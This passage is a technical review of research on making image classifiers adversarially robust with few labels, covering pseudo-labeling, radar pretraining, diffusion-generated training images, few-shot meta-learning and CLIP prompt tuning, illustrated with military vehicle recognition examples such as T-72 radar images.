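Uesato and colleagues tested how accurate the pseudo-labels have to be. They trained the labeling network on 500 to 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, which gave error rates from 48% down to 7%. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the error rate rose from 7% to 23%. Even at 48%, it was 6.3 points higher than with the best method that used no unlabeled images. Their explanation is that training on an image with the wrong label can still make the network stable around that image.

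The source of the images mattered more. When the 32,000 unlabeled images came from the web collection instead of CIFAR-10 itself, robust accuracy was 48.6% instead of 54.1%. That is about three quarters of the gain. Uesato and colleagues then added web images to the full labeled training set, and tested the networks with a 20-step attack and with a stronger one called MultiTargeted:

| Training data | Standard accuracy | Under the 20-step attack | Under MultiTargeted |
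|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, TRADES | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| With 100,000 web images | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| With 200,000 web images | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| With 500,000 web images | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |

The best gain was about 5 points under the weaker attack but less than 1 point under the stronger one. A much deeper network trained with the 200,000 web images reached 56.30% accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack, but its depth may explain part of the increase.

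The largest set did worst, which Uesato and colleagues attribute to images that did not belong to any CIFAR-10 class. Carmon and colleagues gained about 7 points using 500,000 images from the same collection. The difference may come from how each group selected its images. Carmon and colleagues used a classifier with a "none of these" option, while Uesato and colleagues took the results of web searches for the class names and ranked them by the confidence of a classifier that had only the ten classes as options. The two groups also used different networks and attacks, so their results are not directly comparable. Both needed human labels or search terms to find relevant "unlabeled" images.

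Military images can differ from the labeled set far more than this. Shaya's network trained on two simple scenes would give wrong pseudo-labels to 77% of the images from cluttered scenes, well above the error rates Uesato and colleagues tested.

### Fewer labels in the worst case

The evidence so far comes from one simple distribution and two sets of photographs. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, proved a result for every class of classifiers and every distribution. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, the number of labels needed is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

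(VC_U + log(1/δ)) / error

VC_U is the size of the largest set of images that the class can label in every possible way while giving each image and all its allowed perturbations the same label. It is never larger than the ordinary VC dimension and can be far smaller. The learner also needs about as many unlabeled images as a supervised robust learner would need labeled ones.

The earlier example with 300 T-72 images shows why labels can matter so little. Every classifier in that class labels all 300 images "T-72", so the labels carry no information, and VC_U is zero. The learner doesn't know which 200 images occur in practice, but it can find out from unlabeled images. In the worst case, ordinary learning can't replace labels with unlabeled images to a comparable extent.

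The algorithm resembles robust self-training. It learns a classifier from the labeled images, uses it to label the unlabeled ones, and trains a supervised robust learner on those newly labeled images. It differs in the first step, where it counts a candidate classifier as wrong wherever a perturbation could change its answer. Any supervised robust learner can be used in the final step, so the 2026 results on bagging should remove the exponential factor from the number of unlabeled images needed.

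The number of labels needed can still be large. For linear classifiers, VC_U is about 1/γ², where γ is the ℓ2 budget divided by the largest ℓ2 norm an image can have. For 128 × 128 images and an ℓ2 budget of 4, VC_U is about 1,000, compared with an ordinary VC dimension of 16,385. For a robust error of 10%, the bound requires on the order of 10,000 labels, so it guarantees nothing for a class with 200 labels.

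The guarantee also weakens when no classifier in the class is perfect. If the lowest possible robust error is 10%, the algorithm guarantees only that the error will be at most about 30% with the reduced number of labels. Attias and colleagues proved that for some classes no method can guarantee an error below about 15% with so few labels. Getting close to 10% can take as many labels as some of the hardest supervised problems require, even when the distribution of unlabeled images is known exactly.

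### Pretraining on unlabeled images

Self-supervised pretraining uses unlabeled images without assigning them pseudo-labels. A network first learns a task that needs no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, and then learns to name objects from a few labeled examples.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SARATR-X*, pretrained a network on 186,600 radar images from 14 public datasets. The network predicted edges, computed from the ratio of average brightness on opposite sides of each point, because predicting hidden pixels would have made it learn speckle. The team then trained little more than a final layer on 25 types of vehicles, ships and aircraft. With 5, 10 and 20 labeled images per class, accuracy was 76.5%, 80.8% and 85.1%. The same network design pretrained on labeled photographs reached 49.0%, 55.8% and 63.3%. The pretraining set contained the public MSTAR images, apparently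 including some of the test images without their labels, so accuracy on a new vehicle may be lower.

Later work has improved on this. Inkawhich (2025), of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, found in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* that leading networks pretrained on photographs did poorly on radar targets when used unmodified. Further self-supervised training on radar images made one of them, DINOv2, outperform SARATR-X by a wide margin. *SAMBA* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) chose which parts of an image to hide according to how objects scatter radar waves, which improved recognition from few labels. *SARATR-X-v2* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced a prediction target that changed almost a hundred times less than raw pixels when the speckle varied.

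These results show that unlabeled radar images can reduce the need for labels in ordinary recognition, but they are not evidence of adversarial robustness. The "robustness" tests for SARATR-X covered new depression angles and vehicle configurations. Speckle is random, whereas an opponent chooses an adversarial perturbation. One earlier method, UACL (2021), did combine self-supervised learning with adversarial examples on MSTAR.

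On photographs, ordinary pretraining gives almost no protection against small computed perturbations. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports that a large pretrained transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.88% to nearly zero under most attacks. Three networks with adversarial self-supervised pretraining were only 3% to 18% accurate under 20 steps of PGD after they had learned the labels. The paper's own method puts a small classifier on top of a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. One version reached 56% accuracy under AutoAttack, and standard accuracy ranged from 71% to 82% across versions. If the method adds random noise to its input, as diffusion models usually do, the 56% figure could be too high.

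More pretraining data improves robustness to other kinds of image change only slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Plesner et al., 2025) tested 36 pretrained networks on images with colored masks, noise, added objects or a different artistic style. These changes had no perturbation budget and used no gradients. Ten times as many training images lowered the share of successful attacks by about 3.2 percentage points. By the paper's formula, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion lowers that share from 36% to 23%. Making the model ten times as large was associated with a drop of about 13.4 points, though larger models also tended to have more data. The most robust network, a version of DINOv2, had learned from a carefully selected set less than a hundredth the size of some others.

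An opponent can also study a public pretrained network. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes attacks that need only the pretrained network and work regardless of the task its users later train it for. A military that built its classifier on a public network could therefore be vulnerable even if it kept its own labels and final layers secret.

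### When one frame in 10,000 shows the vehicle

Every class is equally common in CIFAR-10, but in raw footage, such as the drone video from Ukraine, a rare vehicle might appear in 1 frame out of 10,000. Suppose the labeling network recognizes the vehicle every time but also marks 0.1% of the other frames by mistake. In a million frames, it would mark the 100 that show the vehicle and about 1,000 that don't, so only about 9% of the frames it marks would actually show the vehicle.

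Overall, 99.9% of its labels are correct, so the usual accuracy figure would not reveal the problem. Adding 200 correctly labeled images of the vehicle brings the class to 1,300 images, of which 300 (23%) are labeled correctly. Uesato and colleagues found that robust training could tolerate about half the labels being wrong, but those errors were not concentrated in a single class.

Either a more accurate labeler or a better selection of frames would help:

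| Frames that show the vehicle | Other frames marked by mistake | Share of marked frames that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 91% |

A false-mark rate of 0.001% is one false mark in 100,000 frames. Just confirming that rate would take about 300,000 frames known not to show the vehicle, with no false marks in any of them.

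Selection could mean keeping only footage from places where the vehicle was known to operate. To get from 9% to 91%, selection would have to make the vehicle a hundred times more common without keeping the frames that confuse the labeler. If the 1,000 false marks are all on similar tanks, discarding footage of empty roads makes the vehicle more common but removes none of the false marks.

An analyst could instead check the 1,100 frames marked in each million, which would take about three hours at ten seconds per frame. If the analyst wrongly accepted 1% of the false marks, 91% of the accepted frames would be correct; at 10%, only half would be. This would again require human labeling, but only of the frames the network had marked.

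An analyst who checks only the frames the network marked won't find the ones it missed. A network trained on a few views of the vehicle will probably miss unfamiliar views, which the training set needs most. Lowering the network's threshold would catch more of them. But if it then also marked 1% of the frames without the vehicle, the analyst would have to check about 10,100 frames per million, which would take 28 hours and yield at most 100 images of the vehicle.

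## Training on images from generative models

A rare vehicle may not appear in any unlabeled footage either, but a developer can still train a generative model on the few labeled images and generate as many new ones as needed. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy by 9 percentage points without any new photographs. However, the generator was trained on 5,000 images per class, and there is much less evidence for generators trained on 200 per class.

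### From 57% to 74% on CIFAR-10

To generate an image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, until the result resembles its training images. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used one in a procedure much like robust self-training:

1. Train a diffusion model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images.
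2. Draw new images from the diffusion model and let the classifier label them.
3. Train a new network robustly on a mixture of original and generated images.

The best earlier network trained on CIFAR-10 alone had a robust accuracy of 57.14% at 8/255. With 100 million generated images and longer training, the same design reached 66.10%, slightly more than the best earlier result with extra real photographs (65.87%).

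*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used larger training runs to reach 73.71%, compared with the 70.69% it reports for *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). Its best network processed 500 million samples, drawn from the original photographs and 300 million different generated images.

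| Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| With 1 million generated images (Gowal and colleagues) | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| With 100 million generated images (Gowal and colleagues) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Generated images only (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.27% | 71.7% |
| With 300 million generated images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

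The first three rows share a network design, but the last two come from different networks, so the images do not account for the whole difference.

Gains since then have been smaller. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) added a diffusion model's internal features as a training signal, which raised the robust accuracy of a smaller network from 67.31% to 67.86%. The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reached 75.28%, 1.6 percentage points above the 2024 result.

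### Why generated images can help at all

A generator's information about a class comes only from its training images and its prior, which consists of the assumptions in its design and any earlier training. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, this information is not enough to lower the robust error. If a generator takes its class averages from a single training image and then draws a million new images, their average is the same poor template that the single image gave. Unlabeled images did lower the error, because they were new draws from the real distribution.

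Generated images can help on CIFAR-10 because they reduce robust overfitting. In Gowal and colleagues' largest run, almost no generated image was used more than once, so the network gained little from memorizing any one of them.

One of their experiments supports this explanation. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million images from it. The images were extremely blurry and contained only the averages and correlations of the training pixels. Still, adding them raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, from 54.44%. The gain is small and comes from the best of several mixing ratios, but it is more than twice the standard deviation between repeated training runs (0.39 points).

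Better generators also produce images that fill the gaps between the training images. Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from each source and checked whether the image most similar to each one was in the training set, in the test set or among the other images from that source. With an ideal generator, the most similar image would be in each of the three groups a third of the time.

| Source of the images | Nearest in training set | Nearest in test set | Nearest in the same 10,000 | Robust accuracy |
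|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup of training images | 90% | 4% | 6% | not tested here |
| Gaussian fit | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 55.37% |
| BigGAN | 15% | 15% | 70% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28% | 27% | 45% | 58.17% |
| Diffusion model | 29% | 29% | 42% | 60.73% |

BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks, which train one network to distinguish generated images from real ones and another to generate images that the first misclassifies as real. The diffusion model's images were as close to unseen test photographs as to the training photographs, so the model was not simply copying its training data.

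Gowal and colleagues also proved when training on generated images can match training on real ones. If the robust network is large enough, three conditions suffice:

- The labeling classifier is right on every realistic image.
- The generator never produces an image that is an adversarial example for that classifier.
- The generator has some chance of producing something close to any realistic image.

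A smaller network also needs a generator that produces each kind of image as often as it really occurs. In practice, the classifier that labels the images can be much less accurate with only a small loss of robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was 60.73% with a labeling classifier that was 95.68% accurate, and 58.15% with one that was 74.47% accurate.

### How close the generated images must be

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, derived a limit on how much robustness a classifier can lose between generated and real images. They define the average robustness Rob of a classifier h as the average distance from an image to the nearest input that h gets wrong. Then

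| Rob(h, generated) − Rob(h, real) | ≤ W

where W is the conditional Wasserstein distance. To compute it, pair the generated T-72 images with real T-72 images so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible, do the same for every other class, and average over the classes.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. If a generated image is 5 units from the nearest error and 2 units from its real partner, the partner is between 3 and 7 units from its own nearest error. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

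The bound applies to the average distance from an image to the nearest error, which does not determine robust accuracy. If every image is 10/255 from the nearest error, robust accuracy at 8/255 is 100%. If the classifier gets half the images wrong without any perturbation and the other half are 20/255 from the nearest error, the average is still 10/255 but robust accuracy is 50%.

W is also hard to compute from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues trained networks to tell generated images from real ones. Without an attack, even a small network did this almost perfectly for every generator they tried. They therefore repeated the test on adversarially perturbed images and measured how quickly accuracy fell toward 50% as the allowed perturbation grew. They judged a generator to be closer to the real distribution when accuracy fell faster.

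This measure correctly ranked seven generators by the robust accuracy of networks trained only on their images. Training on a million images from the best generator, a diffusion model, gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 48.7% from the 50,000 real photographs and 32.4% from the worst generator, a generative adversarial network. The usual measure of image quality, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares statistics of the features that a standard network extracts from generated and real images, and is 0 for a perfect match. FID ranked a version of StyleGAN first, although training on its images gave only 45.0%.

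In ordinary training, closeness between the generated and real distributions does not guarantee that a classifier will work on real images. *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) proved that good results on generated images carry over to real ones if the generator covers everything that occurs in reality and makes none of it too rare. If the generator misses part of reality, a flexible enough classifier can be wrong on almost all of the missing part, even when the Wasserstein distance is tiny. Tests on generated images would not reveal these errors, because the classifier can be nearly perfect on those images.

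The two results are compatible. The classifier in the second one labels a generated image correctly but mislabels an almost identical real one, so it has almost no robustness on the generated images either. A robust classifier can't do this, because if it labels a generated T-72 image correctly under every change of up to 12/255, it also labels any real T-72 image within 4/255 of it correctly under every change of up to 8/255. Odunlami and colleagues proved a related guarantee for standard error. If a classifier's scores change only slowly with the input, its extra error on real images is at most the share of them that are too far from the generated ones.

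Prach and Lampert estimate that even the 300 million images used in the largest experiment are far too few for a typical new image to have a close match among them. These theorems would therefore cover almost no real photographs. Robustness on CIFAR-10 carries over much further than they can explain.

Odunlami and colleagues also tested how badly a classifier that works on generated images can do on real ones. They had four current image generators recreate photographs of big cats and bears from written descriptions. They then trained a network on the generated images with correct labels and on real images with wrong ones, which produced an error of at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Across 90 network designs trained normally on generated images, however, the errors on generated and real images rose and fell together, with a squared correlation of up to 0.92. A developer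 is therefore unlikely to produce such a classifier by accident, but needs real test images to rule it out.

### What more images and more compute buy

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They fitted the loss on attacked test images, combined with the loss on unaltered ones, to a formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

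N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. A larger network shrinks the first term, and more images shrink the second. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. B and E depend on the quality of the images, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by FID.

With images of FID 1.76, close to the best available, the fitted E (the loss that remains with unlimited computation) was 0.56. With perfect images, the formula gives a loss of 0.53 for 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which is lower than the current generator could reach with any amount of computation. In a second version of the formula, the two values were about equal (0.55 and 0.56). In both versions, the generator's quality limits the benefit of adding images, and this limit would probably matter more for a generator trained on few images.

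The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and number of images. As computation increases, the two should grow at about the same rate if the images are good. Earlier work trained networks that were too large on too few images. With the same amount of computation as the 70.69% result, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% by training a network less than a third of the size on more images.

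Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) are more pessimistic about computation in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the best robust accuracy grew only as the 0.01 power of computation. At that rate, ten times the computation would raise robust accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%. The best predictors of robust accuracy were the use of generated images in training, the choice of loss and the size of the network.

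Their exponent probably understates what is possible, because none of their runs used more than a million generated images. They used additional computation for larger networks, more attack steps or more passes over the same data. Bartoldson and colleagues also increased the number of images and got better results, but they agree that computation alone won't solve the problem. Their best network took more than 10²¹ operations. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors, even with unlimited real CIFAR-10 images.

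The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the measured range, but a small experiment with people gave a similar figure. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Their average accuracy on the whole test set was 90.46%, assuming that people would recognize all the other images. A rule that combined their answers with those of GPT-4, a language model that can read images, classified 727 of the attacked images as no longer recognizable as the labeled object. Some clearly showed a different object, such as a horse that now looked like another animal.

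A change of 8/255 can therefore alter an image's correct label, contrary to what robustness tests on CIFAR-10 assume. Excluding those 727 images would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

### A generator trained on 200 images

The largest run used 6,000 generated images for every real one. At that ratio, 200 real images of a vehicle would yield 1.2 million generated ones, all derived from the same 200. If the generator copies its training images, adding its output does little more than repeat them, but if it departs from them, nothing in the data ensures that the new images still show the right vehicle.

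On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, a million generated images raised Gowal and colleagues' robust accuracy from 30.03% to 33.49%. This gain of 3.5 points is smaller than the 6.4 points on CIFAR-10, but both are about 11% of the starting accuracy, so there is no clear sign that having fewer images per class made the generator less useful. However, CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in all, and its generator could learn from every class what fur, sky and edges look like. Ten vehicle classes with 200 images each would provide only 2,000 images.

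Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, tested generators on a dataset closer to that size. It has 362 photographs of 211 people and mannequins with simulated injuries, intended for a robot that would recognize wounds after a disaster. For each of five tasks, such as detecting severe bleeding, they expanded the training set to 2,000 images per class with one of seven generative methods. They compared these methods with AugMix, which only applies random alterations to the real images. No person appeared in both the training and the test images.

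None of the generative methods consistently beat AugMix. The table shows the change in recall (the share of each class that the network finds, averaged over classes) for networks trained end to end. The averages over the five tasks are computed from the published changes.

| Source of the added images | Average change from AugMix (points) | Range over the five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Variations on real images, IP-Adapter | +6.7 | −4.2 to +32.6 |
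| Variations on real images, Img2Img with DreamBooth | +4.2 | −0.9 to +9.3 |
| Variations on real images, Img2Img | +3.8 | −9.7 to +21.8 |
| New images, DreamBooth | −2.2 | −8.2 to +2.3 |
| New images, StyleGAN2 | −2.2 | −20.5 to +8.6 |
| New images, Stable Diffusion | −4.7 | −9.5 to +0.1 |
| New images, OpenAI's image generator | −13.7 | −26.9 to +4.7 |

The three methods that vary a real image did better on average than AugMix, so the negative result is weaker for them than for methods that generate new images. But each task had only about 110 test images, so a few images can move a result by many points. The experiment also used a larger set of welding photographs, starting with 500 real images per class. On that set, AugMix reached a recall of 80.46%, while the five generative methods reached between 75.41% and 77.79%.

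Zhang and colleagues found that StyleGAN2 partly memorized its training images and that Stable Diffusion often produced pictures that no longer matched the injury. They also found that the most convincing pictures tended to be easy cases, with a clean, well-lit wound in full view. Classifiers trained on real images had 11% to 45% higher recall on hand-picked generated images than on comparable real ones. A generator with this tendency would produce images of T-72s in open ground, seen from a good angle, but the classifier needs more images in which a T-72 resembles another tank.

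OpenAI's generator did not learn from the injury photographs and relied on its prior. A prior learned from public photographs may include accurate details of a common tank, but for a rarely photographed one, the generator might draw a plausible tank with the wrong number of road wheels. Robust training would then make the classifier's response to that wrong detail more stable.

These experiments measured recall on unaltered images, so they do not show whether generated images would improve robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, even blurry random images slightly improved accuracy under attack. Theory does not settle the question either. Odunlami and colleagues cite a 2025 bound by Nguyen and colleagues for few-shot models trained on real and generated images together, but it limits the error on real images that no adversary has altered. The bound depends on how differently the model responds to the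 two kinds of image and on how stable it is around individual examples.

Researchers could easily test this directly on photographs by keeping 200 CIFAR-10 images per class, training the diffusion model and the labeling classifier on only those 2,000, and comparing robust accuracy with and without the generated images. The labeling classifier would also be less accurate, adding to any loss from the poorer generator.

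None of the experiments described here used radar or thermal images of vehicles. In the common MSTAR experiment, the third of Gowal and colleagues' conditions would fail, because all the T-72 images show one tank. A generator trained on them has no information about how a T-72 with external fuel barrels looks on radar, unless images of other vehicles supply it. The generator might produce images at headings between the recorded ones, but a smooth blend of two neighboring images could show a pattern of bright points that no real tank produces. Simulated images avoid this blending problem because they are computed from the vehicle's shape. To show whether a generator had added information about T-72s in general, a test would need measured images of a second T-72, with the same attack applied to them as to images of the first.

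## Few-shot robust learning for rarely imaged vehicles

A generator trained on 200 images of a vehicle can add little to what those images contain. Few-shot learning gets the missing information from labeled images of other classes. In tests on photographs, the better methods were trained on 64 other classes and then given five images of each new class. Their robust accuracy was about 30% to 47% on a choice among five classes, where guessing would give 20%.

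### Five vehicle types, five images each

Suppose a military has five labeled radar images of each of five foreign vehicle types. These 25 images are the support set. The classifier must then identify the vehicle type in other images, called query images, each of which shows one of the same five types. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) calls this N-way K-shot classification, for N classes with K labeled images each, so this is a 5-way 5-shot task.

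A deep network trained from scratch on 25 images would mostly memorize them. Meta-learning therefore starts with base classes, which have plenty of labeled images, and turns them into many small practice tasks. For each task, the program picks five base classes at random and fine-tunes the network on five images of each. It then measures the loss on other images of the same classes and adjusts the starting weights so that the next round of fine-tuning works better.

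Most of the experiments use two sets of photographs. MiniImageNet has 100 classes of 600 images each, split into 64 base classes, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. CIFAR-FS divides CIFAR-100 in the same way. There are 7.6 million ways to choose five classes from the 64 base classes.

On a 5-way task with equal numbers of each class, a robust accuracy near 20% is useless, because a classifier that gives every image the same label also scores 20%, and no attack can lower that score.

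### Attacking only the query images

Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, tested three ordinary meta-learning methods with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. All three had a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Their own method, adversarial querying, adds an attack to each practice task:

1. Draw support and query images from the base classes.
2. Fine-tune the network on the unaltered support images.
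3. Perturb the query images to raise the fine-tuned network's loss as much as possible.
4. Adjust the starting weights to lower that loss.

As a formula, this is

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(A(θ, S), x + δ, y) ]

where A(θ, S) stands for the weights after fine-tuning from θ on the support set S, and x is a query image.

The attack alters only the query images because the query loss represents accuracy in use, when an opponent alters new images but not the owner's labeled ones. Leaving the support images unaltered halves the number of attacks computed during training and lets a user add a new vehicle without computing any. Even so, an epoch took 2.7 times as long as in ordinary meta-learning with one method and 4.7 times with another.

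Perturbing the support images as well brought no clear benefit. With MAML, a common meta-learning method that fine-tunes every layer, 5-shot robust accuracy on miniImageNet was 22.55% when the attack perturbed both support and query images and 23.07% when it perturbed only the query images. In the 1-shot test, perturbing both gave robust accuracy about one percentage point higher, but both scores were below 20%.

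The network has to learn robustness from the base classes. When Goldblum and colleagues took a MAML network trained without attacks and fine-tuned it adversarially on the support images, its 5-shot robust accuracy rose only from 0.03% to 1.55%. Fine-tuning only the last layer of an adversarially queried MAML network also helped: robust accuracy reached 25.15%, and standard accuracy rose from 33.45% to 40.06%.

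### Results against weaker attacks

Yin, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning*, had earlier perturbed both support and query images. Their method, ADML, fine-tunes one copy of the network on perturbed support images and tests it on unaltered queries. It fine-tunes a second copy on unaltered support images and tests it on perturbed queries. On 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, ADML's accuracy was 59.38% without an attack and 57.03% with one.

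Yin and colleagues' attack took a single gradient step with a budget of 2, apparently on the scale of 0 to 255. Goldblum and colleagues tested their own implementation of ADML against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 and measured only 18.49% accuracy. The larger budget and the extra steps each explain some of the difference. Plain MAML, which has no defense, classified 28.63% of the attacked images correctly in Yin and colleagues' 1-shot test, but only 3.17% when Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used ten steps at 2/255 in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*.

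They also confirmed that attacking the query images is enough. Their robust version of MAML keeps the ordinary loss alongside the robust one, which preserves more standard accuracy. It also uses a single-step attack during training to save time. They then added as many unlabeled photographs as miniImageNet contains, along with contrastive learning, which trains the network to give altered copies of the same image similar features.

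| Method (1-shot miniImageNet, small network, ten-step PGD at 2/255) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 43.6% | 3.17% |
| Adversarial querying | 29.6% | 24.9% |
| Robust MAML | 40.82% | 23.04% |
| Robust MAML with unlabeled images and contrastive learning | 38.60% | 26.81% |
| Robust backbone with calibrated centroids | 39.23% | 30.77% |

### A robust backbone with a new classifier

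The last row comes from Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), who used no practice tasks in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*. They trained one network on all the base classes with standard adversarial training, then removed its last layer and froze the rest. The frozen part, called the backbone, turns an image into a list of features. For each new class, they averaged the features of the unaltered support images into a centroid, then gave each query image the label of the nearest centroid.

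Robustness can carry over to new classes because the backbone limits how far an attack moves the features. If no allowed perturbation moves the features by more than r, the label cannot change as long as the nearest centroid is closer than any other by more than 2r. The support images are needed only to place the centroids accurately.

One or five images may be unusual, so Subramanya and Pirsiavash calibrated each centroid by pulling it toward similar base classes:

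c = (z + b₁ + b₂) / 3

Here z is the feature list of a support image, and b₁ and b₂ are the centers of the two nearest base classes. With five support images, the centroid is the average of the five results.

The next table gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. R2-D2 is a meta-learning method that refits only the last layer, and ResNet18 is a larger network.

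| Method | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| R2-D2 without attacks in training (Goldblum and colleagues) | 55.2% / 0.0% | 73.0% / 0.0% | 68.4% / 0.0% | 82.8% / 0.0% |
| R2-D2 with adversarial querying (Goldblum and colleagues) | 37.9% / 20.6% | 57.9% / 31.5% | 52.4% / 32.3% | 69.3% / 44.8% |
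| Robust backbone, R2-D2 classifier (Goldblum and colleagues) | 27.9% / 17.7% | 39.1% / 25.3% | 38.2% / 26.8% | 53.3% / 33.3% |
| ResNet18 with adversarial querying (Subramanya and Pirsiavash) | 41.5% / 20.5% | 59.3% / 32.2% | 45.4% / 21.8% | 65.0% / 34.2% |
| Robust ResNet18 backbone, calibrated centroids (Subramanya and Pirsiavash) | 45.0% / 21.4% | 61.3% / 33.4% | 48.9% / 27.2% | 64.4% / 39.1% |

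With one image per class, no method on miniImageNet did meaningfully better than a classifier that ignores the image. R2-D2 with adversarial querying gained 11 to 13 points when given five images per class instead of one.

Goldblum's team found that meta-learning clearly beat a robust backbone, but Subramanya and Pirsiavash found the backbone slightly or clearly better. The training recipe seems to matter as much as the approach. For example, averaging the backbone's weights over training added about 3 points to 5-shot robust accuracy on miniImageNet. On CIFAR-FS, the original version of adversarial querying still has the highest scores in the table, and a variant with the TRADES loss reached 46.5% with five images. The backbone is more convenient because one training run works for every new class.

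Adding artificial data can lower robust accuracy. One method draws many feature vectors from a Gaussian distribution around each new class and trains a classifier on them. In the 5-shot test on miniImageNet, this classifier had a robust accuracy of 19.49%, compared with 30.63% for one trained on the real support images alone. Subramanya and Pirsiavash suspect that the artificial features bias the classifier toward unaltered images because they all imitate the features of such images.

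AutoAttack would probably lower all these scores. One experiment on CIFAR-FS also measured certified accuracy. With one image per new class, a backbone trained for provable robustness reached 28.12% accuracy under PGD and 23.25% certified accuracy, which is barely more than always giving the same answer would guarantee.

In *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) also favor a backbone, arguing that too many practice tasks can make the network overfit to the base classes. Their training gives more weight to images on which the attack raises the loss most, and adds a small network to restore the features of attacked images. In *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation of Similarity*, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2024) found that learning from visual similarity and learning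 from class labels give different kinds of robustness, and combined the two.

### Prompt tuning of vision-language models

Much of the recent work starts from CLIP, a network trained to match web images with their captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a tank", so it can do this without labeled images. It has almost no adversarial robustness of its own. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet falls from 59.69% to 1.15% under attack.

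*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) sorts defenses into three families: retraining CLIP's image network on attacked images, prompt tuning, and test-time methods that need no training. Prompt tuning replaces the words in CLIP's text prompt with numbers learned from a few images, and the adversarial version learns them from attacked images. *MoAPT* (2025) trains a mixture of such prompts. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead trains small additions to CLIP's weights.

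*Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024) tuned prompts on 16 images per ImageNet class, or 1.25% of the training set. On other datasets, the tuned model averaged 48.18% standard accuracy and 25.06% robust accuracy, compared with 41.96% and 12.97% for an earlier method. Several of the usual test sets have about 100 classes, so 25% is far above guessing.

By 2026 the reported scores were much higher. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting* reports a robust accuracy of 58.42% on ImageNet for its own method, compared with about 22% for earlier prompt-tuning methods. On pet breeds, the method's robust accuracy of 81.68% is only 3 points below its standard accuracy. Such a small gap can be a sign of gradient masking, so a developer should test the method against an attack tailored to it before relying on it. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) reports that adversarial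 prompt tuning improves robustness on the classes used for tuning but overfits, so the robustness generalizes poorly.

Prompt tuning now handles more classes than meta-learning does. The scores do not show that it needs less data, because the 5-way tests of meta-learning differ too much from the tests of CLIP. CLIP was also probably trained on captioned pictures of most of its test classes, so they are less new to it than miniImageNet's test classes are to meta-learned models. It may recognize a T-72 because news photographs show it, but probably not a rarely photographed vehicle, and the web holds few labeled radar images of either. Inkawhich found that networks trained on photographs did poorly on radar targets when used unmodified, which suggests that CLIP would too.

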